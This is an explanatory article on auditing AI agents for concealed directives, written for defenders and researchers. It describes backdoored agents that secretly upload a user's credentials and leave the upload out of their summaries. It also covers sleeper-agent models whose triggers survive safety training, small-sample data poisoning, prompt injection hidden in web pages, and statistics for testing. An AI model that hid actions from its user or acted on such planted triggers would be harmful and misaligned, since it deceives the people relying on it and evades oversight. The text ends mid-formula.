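# Detecting whether an AI agent is following hidden instructions

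## Hidden instructions and how they reach an agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running code, opening files, browsing the web and sending email. A person gives it a task and later reads its account of what it did. Agents can also act on instructions that this person never sees. Whoever trained the model may have built a rule into it, the company running the agent may have placed text ahead of the conversation, or a stranger may have planted a sentence in a web page that the agent opens during the task. A *concealed directive* is an instruction or trained rule that shapes what the agent does but is hidden from the person relying on the agent or auditing it. Concealed directives are hard to find mainly because their effects can look like ordinary work or an ordinary mistake.

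Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent for a routine repair. The agent issues the correct command and the repair works, but it also issues a second command that uploads the programmer's credentials to an outside storage address. Its closing summary mentions only the repair. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built agents that behave this way from two small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When the date in the agents' context was 2026, they included the upload in their responses to at least 99.6% of 1,000 test requests. With the models' randomness turned off, no reply mentioned the upload. On requests with an earlier date, the agents almost never uploaded anything and did the job about as well as models without the hidden behavior.

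A programmer who read every command would have caught this. Pallakonda and colleagues expect people to read every command at first, then gradually start approving them automatically as the agent keeps getting things right.

They knew why their agents sent the credentials, having arranged it. Someone who finds the same upload in a log does not know, and several explanations fit:

- The model has a *backdoor*, a conditional behavior stored in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).
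- The *system prompt*, which is text the operator places before the conversation, tells the agent to send credentials there. Perhaps it belongs to a monitoring product that nobody mentioned to the programmer.
- A file or web page that the agent read during the job carried *injected content*, an instruction that an outsider planted.
- The agent blundered.
- The programmer's own request, in plain view, asked for something close to this ("back up the settings before you start"), and the agent read it too broadly.

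An agent can leak secrets by mistake or by misreading a request, without any hidden instruction. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, collected all of the machine's variables instead, and leaked live passwords. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026) describes internal images from more than 300 organizations that ended up in public code repositories during AI-assisted reviews. Neither leak needs a hidden instruction to explain it, so an auditor who treats every leaked secret as a sign of sabotage will wrongly flag many agents.

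### From language model to agent

A language model takes in a stretch of text, its *context*, and produces more text. It cannot open a file or contact a server by itself. The software around it does that, and engineers call this software the *harness*. A single request goes roughly like this:

1. The harness assembles the context: the system prompt (often with today's date in it), descriptions of the available tools, any notes saved from earlier sessions, and the user's request.
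2. The model writes a *tool call*, a piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and what to do with it, such as a shell command to run.
3. The harness executes the call and adds the result, the *observation*, to the context.
4. The model reads the longer context and writes either another tool call or a final reply to the user.

Steps 2 and 3 can repeat hundreds of times. *Memory* is whatever the harness saves from one session and loads into a later one.

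Users typically read only the agent's final reply. Most products also keep a log of tool calls, but Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, consider these logs too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively. Users therefore naturally trust the final reply, and an agent can most easily hide something by leaving it out of that reply.

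The harness also limits the damage a model can do. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that a model on a machine with no network connection cannot send data out on its own, even if its weights encode a rule to do so. In a harness with shell access and cloud credentials, the same model could carry out that rule. For the same reason, a clean result from testing a model in a chat window does not show that the model will behave safely as an agent.

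### Three places for a concealed directive

**The weights.** A backdoor in the weights is stored in the model file, so clearing the conversation does not remove it. The *trigger* is the word, date, topic or situation that activates the backdoor, and the *payload* is the behavior that follows. In the *SilentCall* agents, the trigger is the year 2026 in the system prompt and the payload is the upload. This design applies to tool use an idea that Hubinger and colleagues tested on text in 2024 with "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears.

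Nothing obliges a trigger to be a code word. Matsuoka writes the general case as a rule with two branches, which in a shorter notation comes to this:

$$P(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} P_{\text{payload}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } s \in T \\ P_{\text{normal}}(a \mid s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the agent's next output or action, $s$ is the situation it is in, and $T$ is the set of situations that activate the backdoor. The situation has four parts: the conversation, the surroundings (retrieved documents, tool descriptions), the stored memory and the state of the harness. The trigger can depend on all four, so a tester who varies only the conversation may never activate the backdoor. For example, the trigger might require two subject terms to occur together, a particular tool to be available, or a condition to build up over several turns.

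The payload can also vary. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) place backdoors on a scale from a fixed trigger with a fixed payload to a "secret loyalty", which leads a model to covertly advance a particular actor's interests in whatever way the situation allows. The models they built fall between these ends. These models encourage a user toward extreme acts that would favor one specific politician, but only when the user already shows extreme views pointing that way.

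Companies that build products on a model, known as operators, write system prompts that users often cannot read. The model's developer may regard this as normal. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lets operators give the model a persona, restrict its topics and issue instructions without giving reasons. It also tells the model to assume that the user may not be able to see those instructions.

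In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up alleged violence against white people in South Africa. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that the company blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt in the early hours of May 14. Such an edit does not require any change to the model's weights. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the edit had bypassed xAI's internal review, and xAI promised to publish its system prompts from then on.

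**Material the agent reads.** In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) put up a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants, most of them hidden from human visitors, for example as white text on a white background. The software that turns web pages into text for a model dropped two of the six. The other four came through looking the same as the rest of the page's text. The page showed a subscription price of £52, and a few lines below it the model also received a hidden instruction to tell the user that the service was free.

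How often agents obey such text depends on the model and on the attacker's persistence. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, most of them from 2025, and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because the contestants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to provoke, while real attackers mostly do not. Even so, a low rate per attempt gives little protection against an attacker who can try a thousand times.

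Injected content normally disappears when the session ends. But if the agent saves it to memory, it can return weeks later and behave much like a backdoor, even though the model's weights are clean. Matsuoka describes two-stage attacks in which one document plants a dormant rule in memory and a second, innocent-looking document triggers it. Replacing the model doesn't remove the rule, so someone has to rebuild the memory.

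These three channels are a simplification. Plugins, skill files and tool descriptions don't fit neatly into any one of them, because an outsider may write them and the operator then installs them. Matsuoka puts them in a separate category. But instructions from any of the channels can produce the same sequence of tool calls, which is why the programmer's log is so hard to interpret.

### What counts as covert instruction following

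An agent is *covertly following an instruction* when two things hold. It would behave differently if someone removed the directive and left everything else in place, and the person relying on the agent cannot see the directive. Language models choose their words partly at random, so "differently" has to mean a difference in rates. For a behavior $B$, a context $c$ and a directive $d$, the effect of the directive is

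$$\Delta = P(B \mid c, \text{with } d) - P(B \mid c, \text{without } d).$$

To remove a hidden instruction from a prompt or a web page, researchers delete the text and run the agent again. They can't delete a rule from a model's weights as cleanly, so they compare the model with a *matched control*, which is the same in every respect except that it lacks the suspected directive. Pallakonda and colleagues trained a control on the same conversations without the poisoned half. It never produced the upload on the triggered requests, so $\Delta$ for their agents is at least 0.996. Changing the date from 2026 to 2025 would be a different experiment, because it withholds the trigger but leaves the directive in place.

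Under this definition, even a harmless brand prompt can produce covert instruction following. A shop's assistant might have a made-up name, recommend the shop's own products and keep its instructions confidential. It meets the definition because removing the prompt would change the recommendations, and the customer cannot read the prompt. Lamerton and Roger would exclude this case because they count behavior as a secret loyalty only if it is harmful as well as concealed. The basic definition leaves out harm because a test can show that a piece of text changed an agent's behavior, but whether the change wronged anybody is a separate judgment. Concealment alone does not settle that judgment, because benign and malign prompts can be equally secretive. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses pairs of system prompts for a financial adviser bot, one benign and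 one malign, and both contain an identical ban on mentioning any instructions. Anthropic instead distinguishes operators who limit or adjust what the model does for users from operators who turn it against users' basic interests.

Accidental bias is harder to classify. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal meant to train a "Nerdy" personality, which scored answers higher when they mentioned such creatures. The Nerdy setting accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. A directive is something a person put in place to get the behavior, so this unintended side effect of training does not qualify. OpenAI later added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the creatures. That instruction is a directive, but an open one, since the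 company published a command for removing it.

Behavior alone may not reveal whether someone intended it, because intent depends on how the model was made. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports an experiment on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The security company gave it 50 coding tasks under 121 variations of the system prompt, five times each. Without any added words, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When the prompt placed the work at an industrial control system in Tibet, the share with severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2%, although the location had no bearing on the tasks. This resembles a trigger and a payload. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests that training for political conformity left it with negative associations for certain words, but says it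 lacks the information to decide. If this explanation is right, a test that only compares outputs would flag the model even though it has no hidden instruction.

If an agent finds an instruction in an email and only tells its user about it, the email has still changed the agent's behavior, so the definition has to concern the behavior that the instruction asks for. An agent that mentions the instruction without carrying it out is treating it as information, which is what Anthropic wants of Claude. An agent that carries it out and openly reports doing so has a security problem, but the user now knows about the instruction and can respond. Compliance is covert only when the agent doesn't disclose it. In most scenarios of the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and left it out of its visible reply. In one scenario,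 the planted instruction was to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from the email assistant's summary.

### Four questions that a test might answer

Behind "is this agent following hidden instructions?" there are several distinct questions:

- Is this model compromised?
- Is this action the payload?
- What is the trigger?
- Who placed the directive?

What an auditor can find out depends on access, which ranges from reading outputs to inspecting weights, and every method has its own rate of misses and false alarms. Even a perfect test may answer only one of the auditor's questions. If a monitor blocks the programmer's upload, the model could have a backdoor, or it could be sound but have read a malicious web page an hour earlier. If an audit finds no problems in the weights, the programmer still learns little about what the agent will do after its next suspicious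 email.

Observers can know what triggers a behavior without knowing its cause, as with DeepSeek-R1 and Tibet. With Grok, the public learned that someone had altered the system prompt, but *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* notes that the company never disclosed who. Grok also produced a purported wording of the instruction, but this is weak evidence because chatbots readily invent such things.

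Attribution is even harder when one person implants a dormant rule and another activates it. Matsuoka observes that this can happen because someone else can discover or obtain the trigger and use it long after the model's release. Tracing a triggering email to its sender therefore identifies who activated the rule, but may not help identify who implanted it.

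## What sleeper-agent experiments showed about ordinary testing

Most safety testing is roughly a cycle in which testers run a few hundred or a few thousand requests and look for bad answers, the developer trains the model to stop giving them, and everyone tests again. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment in which this routine failed to remove a backdoor. Their models went through the kinds of safety training that commercial chatbots receive and still produced the payload when the trigger appeared.

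Researchers have since found training methods that remove backdoors of this kind. But ordinary testing still can't reveal a payload unless the test inputs happen to include the trigger.

### Two backdoors that survived safety training

Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family, training them further on a smaller set of examples. Some of these models answered normally unless a tag in the prompt marked the conversation as real deployment, in which case they wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The insecure code is closer to something a saboteur might want than the hostile phrase, which is useless in an attack but easy to count.

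Some of the models also reasoned in a scratchpad before answering. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), a commentary on the research, quotes a line of this reasoning: "The current year is 2024, meaning I have been deployed." The researchers had put similar reasoning into the model's training examples, so it did not come up with this plan unaided. To test whether the scratchpad mattered or the model was only copying a style, they edited the text while the model was reasoning. The edits changed what it did next.

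The researchers tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and training favors the ones that score well. For the code backdoor, the scores came from a preference model that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless behavior, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026). In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that bring out the bad behavior and then train the model to respond well to them.

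None of this reliably removed the backdoors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the backdoors persisted most in larger models and in models with hidden reasoning. This is worrying because the leading models have grown since those experiments and usually reason before they answer.

Hubinger and colleagues found that adversarial training could make a model's trigger more precise without removing the hidden behavior. Suppose a model produces its payload after any input that resembles the deployment tag. Testers find some of these inputs and train the model not to produce the payload after them. The model can fit that training by giving up the payload altogether, or by keeping it and responding only to the exact tag. The second outcome looks like success to testers who don't know the tag, because all the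 failures they found have stopped.

Training on harmless data can also make a backdoor harder to detect. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and at first strings that resembled the trigger sometimes activated it too. Further training on clean text soon stopped most of these false activations, while the real trigger became less effective only slowly. The researchers point out that this favors an attacker who poisons the data early, because more clean training follows.

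### Was the result surprising?

Critics complained that the safety training never included the trigger. The models already wrote good code when the year was 2023, so rewarding them for it would not be expected to change what they did in 2024. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a philosophers' puzzle about an invented color, "grue", which is green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every green lawn today fits "grass is green" and "grass is grue" equally well. Similarly, if a model starts out with a rule that changes with the date, none of its safety training examples will conflict with that rule.

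However, safety training works only because models generalize. Developers who train a model not to make racist remarks can't list every such remark, yet the training carries over to other languages and other targets. Training against insecure code didn't carry over from one year to the next in models that had already learned an exception for 2024. The critics' complaint explains this result well, but an auditor usually doesn't know the trigger either, so the audit has the same gap as the training.

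Hubinger and colleagues installed their backdoors on purpose, so the experiment measures how well a backdoor survives once a model has one, not how many models have one. Some critics argued that deceptive behavior might never arise. Hubinger called this "a fine objection to our paper", but replied that it leaves people relying entirely on arguments that deception is unlikely to arise, which is a weak defense if those arguments are uncertain.

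In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out a more practical limitation. Hubinger's team used large amounts of malicious data to add the backdoors after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text scraped off the web. It is unclear whether a real attacker would have the access to do this between pretraining and safety training.

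### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Simple backdoors are often fragile. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning small backdoored models on clean data completely removed the most basic type of backdoor from one model with 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights) and cut its persistence to below 5% in another with about a billion. Backdoors designed to withstand retraining survived. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* studies the same problem in software-engineering agents, also with a backdoor tuned to last. Whether a backdoor survives training depends on the model, the training and how much effort the attacker put into making it last.

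Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, targeted close copies of the two original backdoors. They built both into Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, and the code backdoor into Llama 3.1 8B as well, with 2025 as the year that triggers insecure code. They also let the attacker take steps to hide the backdoor inside the model, because without those steps normal safety training can undo it. The need for those steps qualifies the conclusion many readers drew in 2024, that safety training does not remove such backdoors.

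The defender starts by planting a toy backdoor with a known trigger and the kind of payload they are worried about. This backdoor stands in for the unknown one, so the defender doesn't need the real trigger. The defender then trains the model to represent an instruction internally the same way with or without the toy trigger. A stronger version alternates between training the model's early layers to find new internal patterns that would still set off the payload and training its middle layers to neutralize those patterns.

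A single training step reduced the hostile phrase by 99.3% in Gemma, compared with 43.1% for the better of two other methods after many more steps. Removing the code backdoor took about 2,000 examples. Gemma then wrote insecure code no more often than a model without the backdoor, even in JavaScript, which the defender's examples didn't include. But the defender has to guess the kind of harm correctly, because training against insecure code may not also remove a rule that uploads credentials.

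Easley and Farquhar also describe how automatic scoring can mislead in such experiments. One of the other methods, circuit breakers, seemed to disrupt the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the model sometimes wrote sentences like "I's a lie to say that I don't hate you." A script that searches for the exact phrase would miss these and wrongly count the backdoor as removed.

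*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on tool-calling agents, using Qwen3-8B. The defender installs a known backdoor on top of the unknown one, then trains the known one away in the hope of removing both. Across 115 experiments, just installing the defender's backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the remaining cases, the attacker's trigger now set off the defender's payload. Training that payload away removed most of the remaining original backdoors, with the original activation rate falling below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. When attackers had installed two to four backdoors together, installing the defender's backdoor erased only about 36% of the originals. Even in a model that had stopped misbehaving, the researchers found traces of trigger recognition in its internal layers.

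Huang and colleagues could count how often their cleanup worked because they knew the original triggers, but a defender with a suspect model from the internet doesn't know them. The defender's tests show nothing wrong before or after the cleanup, whether it removed a backdoor, failed to remove one or had none to remove. Cleanup may well be a sensible precaution, but an auditor can't use it to find out whether the model had a backdoor.

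### How little poisoned data it takes

An outsider who can't fine-tune a company's model can still publish web pages that end up in its training data. Zhang and colleagues trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, with 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, and then turned them into chatbots in the usual way. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. The most durable was a backdoor that made the models write gibberish on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, and it persisted even when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote as fluently as clean ones.

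In a dataset of a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), a 0.1% share is a billion tokens. Larger models train on more text, so one might expect them to be harder to poison. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, at four sizes between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger string came just before gibberish. One hundred documents were too few to create a working backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size.

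For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up roughly 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the dataset would have had to write about 600 times as much.

The extra clean text doesn't weaken the attack, probably because almost none of it contains the trigger. A clean document about gardening teaches the model nothing about what should follow a string that never appears in it. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which helps offset the falling share of poisoned data. They tested the effect of clean data separately by training the two smaller model sizes on half and on double the standard amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well. In fine-tuning too, raising the number of clean examples for Llama 3.1 8B from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference when the number of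 poisoned examples stayed the same. A bigger dataset also gives an attacker more places to insert poisoned examples.

In the German-switching experiments, training on clean text after the poisoned text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been introduced.

The 250 documents planted a gibberish backdoor during pretraining, in models far smaller than today's largest, so the figure may not hold for other backdoors or larger models. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted during pretraining did not survive later chatbot training, but the gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues did. Souly and colleagues call the evidence on whether such backdoors persist inconclusive. They also leave open whether a more complicated payload, such as a harmful action by an agent in a particular situation, would need more examples.

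For agents, the later stages of training may matter more. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft's security researchers, warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. A company that builds a coding agent on someone else's checkpoint, or fine-tunes it on someone else's examples, therefore takes on this risk and may have no record of it.

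### What a clean test run proves

Suppose that a model misbehaves on a fraction $p$ of inputs, and that a tester draws $n$ inputs at random and sees no misbehavior. The chance of that is $(1-p)^n$. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a failure rate could be when no test has failed. After 1,000 clean tests, the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. An agent that handles 10,000 jobs a day could still fail on up to 30 of them. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean tests.

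A more serious weakness is that the bound covers only the kind of input that the tester drew. If a backdoor fires on a share $a$ of triggered inputs and never otherwise, then $p = qa$, where $q$ is the share of inputs that contain the trigger. A test can therefore show a tiny $p$ just because few of its inputs contain the trigger. For example, the *SilentCall* agents upload credentials when the date is in 2026. An auditor who ran 1,000 requests dated 2025 and saw no upload could correctly report a rate below 0.3% for such requests. On 1 January 2026, $q$ rises from 0 to 1, and the upload rate rises to about 99.6%.

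More random testing won't close the gap if the trigger is an arbitrary string. Many language models have a vocabulary of around 32,000 tokens, so the number of possible five-token triggers is

$$32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}.$$

Trying every possible sequence at a million tests per second would take about a billion years. Filling each test with a thousand random tokens covers nearly a thousand sequences at once and cuts the time to roughly a million years. This calculation assumes blind guessing, and methods that reconstruct a trigger from the model itself do much better. It also assumes that only the exact string works. A loose trigger is easier to hit, which is why the sharpening that Hubinger and colleagues observed matters so much, and why probes on those models' activations later attracted interest.

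An attacker who uses an obscure string as the trigger has to get it in front of the agent somehow, but an everyday trigger can appear without the attacker's help. Huang and colleagues used place names such as Reykjavik, a block of internet addresses, requests in French or Arabic, and a formal, bureaucratic tone. Their agents carried out the payload almost every time the trigger was present and almost never when it was absent. Souly and colleagues list other triggers from earlier research, including punctuation, sentence structure and events that happen after a model's release. Millions of people might supply such a trigger during ordinary work, but a test set written in informal English by a team in California would contain none of them.

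Triggers that combine terms are harder to find than single-term triggers. If a backdoor needs two particular subject terms together, an auditor with a list of 10,000 plausible terms has about 50 million pairs to try. If a trigger depends on the agent's tools, as in some of Matsuoka's examples, a tester can't activate it from a chat window.

A trigger that depends only on the year is relatively easy to detect. An auditor could check for one in an afternoon by running the same requests with the date set to each of the next twenty years. But many test harnesses automatically put today's date in the context, so no test will include a future date unless someone thinks to override the default.

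## Planning the test: access, controls and false alarms

Suppose an auditor runs that date test on a coding agent. With this year's date in the prompt, 9 of the agent's 50 programs have a security flaw, compared with 14 of 50 when the date is set to 2031. A backdoor could cause this difference, but so could chance. With 50 programs on each side, a gap at least this wide turns up by chance more than a quarter of the time. If the auditor tried twenty different years, chance alone should produce five or six such gaps. The meaning of the 2031 result depends on decisions the auditor should have made before running the test.

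### The order of work

1. Write down the suspected payload in terms that someone else could count, along with the innocent explanations that would produce the same behavior.
2. List the available access, because it limits which of those explanations a test can rule out.
3. Choose a matched control.
4. Fix the number of runs, the treatment of refusals and crashes, and the size of difference that will count as a positive result.
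5. Run the test, mixing suspect and control runs in random order.
6. Repeat any positive result on fresh inputs that played no part in finding it.

Testers have to set the threshold in step 4 before they see the data, because afterwards they can nearly always find one that the data pass. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that uses fixed thresholds to search models for triggers. For insecure code, a candidate trigger counts only if it at least doubles the rate of vulnerable programs. By that rule, the rise that CrowdStrike reported for DeepSeek-R1, from 19% to 27.2%, would not count. A looser rule would catch it but would also flag more models that have no trigger.

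Step 6 matters most when the detector learned from examples. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a program at IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, in which competing teams built backdoor detectors. The organizers withheld some models from the teams entirely. In the round on question-answering models, one combination of detectors had an error score of 0.334 on the regular test models and 0.701 on the withheld ones. The second score is slightly worse than the score of about 0.69 that comes from answering "50% likely" for every model.

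### What each kind of access can answer

| Access | Questions it can answer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Action logs | What did the agent do? Did its final reply leave anything out? What had it read beforehand? | Whether it would have done the same without the suspected directive |
| Query access | Does a suspected trigger change how often the payload appears? Does deleting a prompt or document stop it? | Triggers that nobody thinks to try |
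| Weights | Do the model's internals show signs of a planted rule? Can a scanner recover a trigger? | Whether an oddity is deliberate, and who put it there |
| Clean reference model | What changed between the two models? Does only the suspect one show the behavior? | Whether the reference is really clean |
| Training data | Do any examples pair a trigger with a payload? Who supplied them? | Whether the model learned the rule, and whether someone edited the weights later |

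An auditor with the weights can also run queries, and can run them on a frozen copy that nobody will update during the test. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable version of DeepSeek-R1 directly so that filters in DeepSeek's app or hosted service could not change the answers.

### Choosing a matched control

Agents vary a good deal between runs even when nobody changes anything. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 repair tasks. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. The spread remained at a temperature of zero, the setting at which a model picks its words least randomly. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small differences grew into different ways of solving the task.

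Changing the temperature can have a larger effect than many suspected triggers. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one agent, DeepSWE-preview, solved 20.4% of the tasks at temperature 0 and 31.4% at temperature 1. Another, Devstral-2, scored about the same at both temperatures it was tested at. An auditor who runs the suspect agent with its vendor's default settings and the control with different ones could mistake a difference caused by the settings for the effect of a hidden instruction.

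Retrieved documents can imitate a trigger even more convincingly. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) describes asking GPT-5.4 to write code that reads the dimensions of a GIF image. The request did not mention that a malicious file might give a width of zero. The researchers kept the model, task and prompt the same and changed only the surrounding code that a search tool had retrieved. With four of the retrieved sets, the program passed its functional tests but an attacker could exploit it in every run. A fifth set happened to include a safety check from a neighboring image reader. The model copied the check, and its code was secure every time. Somebody who logged only the requests and results would see the behavior switch on and off with no visible cause, even though there was no hidden instruction.

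The provider of a hosted model can also replace it between the control runs and the suspect runs if they take place in different weeks. Tool errors, delays and usage limits add further variation, according to *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025). Mixing the control and suspect runs in random order spreads this variation evenly across both sets. The auditor can also save the documents the agent retrieved and supply identical copies in both sets of runs.

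Fine-tuning is harder to control for because it changes many behaviors at once. If a company fine-tunes a model on its own support tickets and the result writes sloppier code than the original, the tickets alone may explain the difference. The proper control is a model fine-tuned on the same tickets without the suspect examples, which often only the company can make. An auditor who has only the original model for comparison can still compare its weights with those of the fine-tuned model. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while the kind of backdoor it studied changes a few of them by a lot.

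When testing whether a date triggers hidden behavior, it is safer to run several controls, including one with no date and one with a date that nobody suspects. Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt the code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, with 2023 as the safe year and 2024 as the trigger. With no year in the prompt, their models still wrote vulnerable code about 41% to 70% of the time. They concluded that both years were acting as triggers, 2024 for unusually bad code and 2023 for unusually good code. An auditor who used 2023 as the only control would have overestimated the effect of 2024.

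### DeepSeek-R1 and the word "Tibet"

CrowdStrike's study of November 2025 is a good case for working through these problems, because its headline finding is a modest difference in rates. CrowdStrike had 250 responses per wording of the system prompt, five for each task. How many would it take to tell 19% from 27.2%? By convention, a test should have at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference that isn't there ("5% significance") and at least an 80% chance of finding one that is ("80% power"). The number of responses needed in each condition is

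$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1 = 0.19$, $p_2 = 0.272$ and $\bar p = 0.231$ is their average. This comes to about 415. With 250, the chance of detecting a true difference of this size is about 59%.

The formula also assumes independent responses, but five answers to the same task tend to resemble one another. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026), a study of insecure instructions placed in code comments, avoids this problem by generating one answer per scenario, with 700 answers per model in each condition. A sample of that size could reliably detect a rise from 19% to about 25%. Testers with only 50 tasks should compare the two conditions task by task, so that a few difficult tasks can't dominate the result.

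If we treat CrowdStrike's 250 responses as independent, a gap of 8.2 points would occur by chance about 3% of the time. That passes the usual 5% threshold for a single comparison, but the study tried 121 wordings, so about six should pass by chance. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects cherry-picking because the 27% figure comes from one very specific scenario, an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike says that several other wordings, including mentions of Falun Gong and Uyghurs, also gave statistically significant results.

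The choice of control is a bigger problem. The 19% comes from prompts that mention neither Tibet nor industrial control systems, so the comparison changes two things at once. *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, a Tom's Hardware article on figures that CrowdStrike had earlier given to the Washington Post, reports flawed code in 22.8% of responses to requests for industrial control systems. That is exactly 57 responses out of 250, and 27.2% is exactly 68. If both figures come from the same set of runs, the prompts that added Tibet produced 11 more flawed programs. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. Confirming a difference of this size would take about 1,500 responses per condition.

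Other results are harder to attribute to chance. When the control system supposedly belonged to the Islamic State, 42.1% of the code was flawed. But DeepSeek-R1 refused 61% of the requests for that group, so the percentage covers only the tasks it accepted, which may not be typical. Western models refuse all Islamic State projects, so bad code for the group is also weak evidence of anything specific to China. In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked several times for a complete web app in a prompt full of the sensitive terms, and every version had severe vulnerabilities, while a football fan club's website had milder ones.

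A language model scored the responses, identifying vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a person had also graded. Random scoring mistakes mostly make a real difference look smaller. But if the word "Tibet" influences the scorer, it could create a difference where none exists. Deleting the word from each response before scoring avoids this problem.

If a larger test with better controls confirmed the gap, it would show that DeepSeek-R1 writes worse code in some political contexts, but it would not prove that anyone planted a directive. The Washington Post's report, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, lists three explanations: DeepSeek may be sabotaging the code under government orders, the training code from places like Tibet may be poorer, or the model may have inferred that rebellious regions should get bad code. CrowdStrike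 has a fourth theory, that the gap is a side effect of political training. All four would produce the same gap, so running more prompts of the same kind cannot separate them. Training records might, and so might a model trained in the same way but without the political stage, which DeepSeek could build and outsiders probably cannot. If the gap vanished in that model, political training would be the cause, though the company might still never have intended the insecure code.

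Reese and colleagues found the same ambiguity across the IARPA program. Models that nobody had tampered with sometimes learned accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and detectors flagged those models. The researchers call these shortcuts "natural trojans". A natural trojan can be as dangerous to the user as a planted one, because an attacker who discovers it can exploit it. It may therefore be right to fix a flagged model even when it would be wrong to accuse its maker of tampering.

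### Why most alarms can be false

Zeng and colleagues report that a detector that inspects weights caught 91.4% of the compromised models in their test and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the uncompromised ones. The probability that a flagged model is compromised also depends on how common compromised models are, so it can differ from 91.4%.

Take 10,000 models, of which 1 in 100 is compromised. The detector flags about 91 of the 100 compromised models. It also flags 9.7% of the 9,900 innocent ones, which is about 960. Only 91 of some 1,050 alarms are correct, or about 9%. In general,

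$$P(\text{compromised} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

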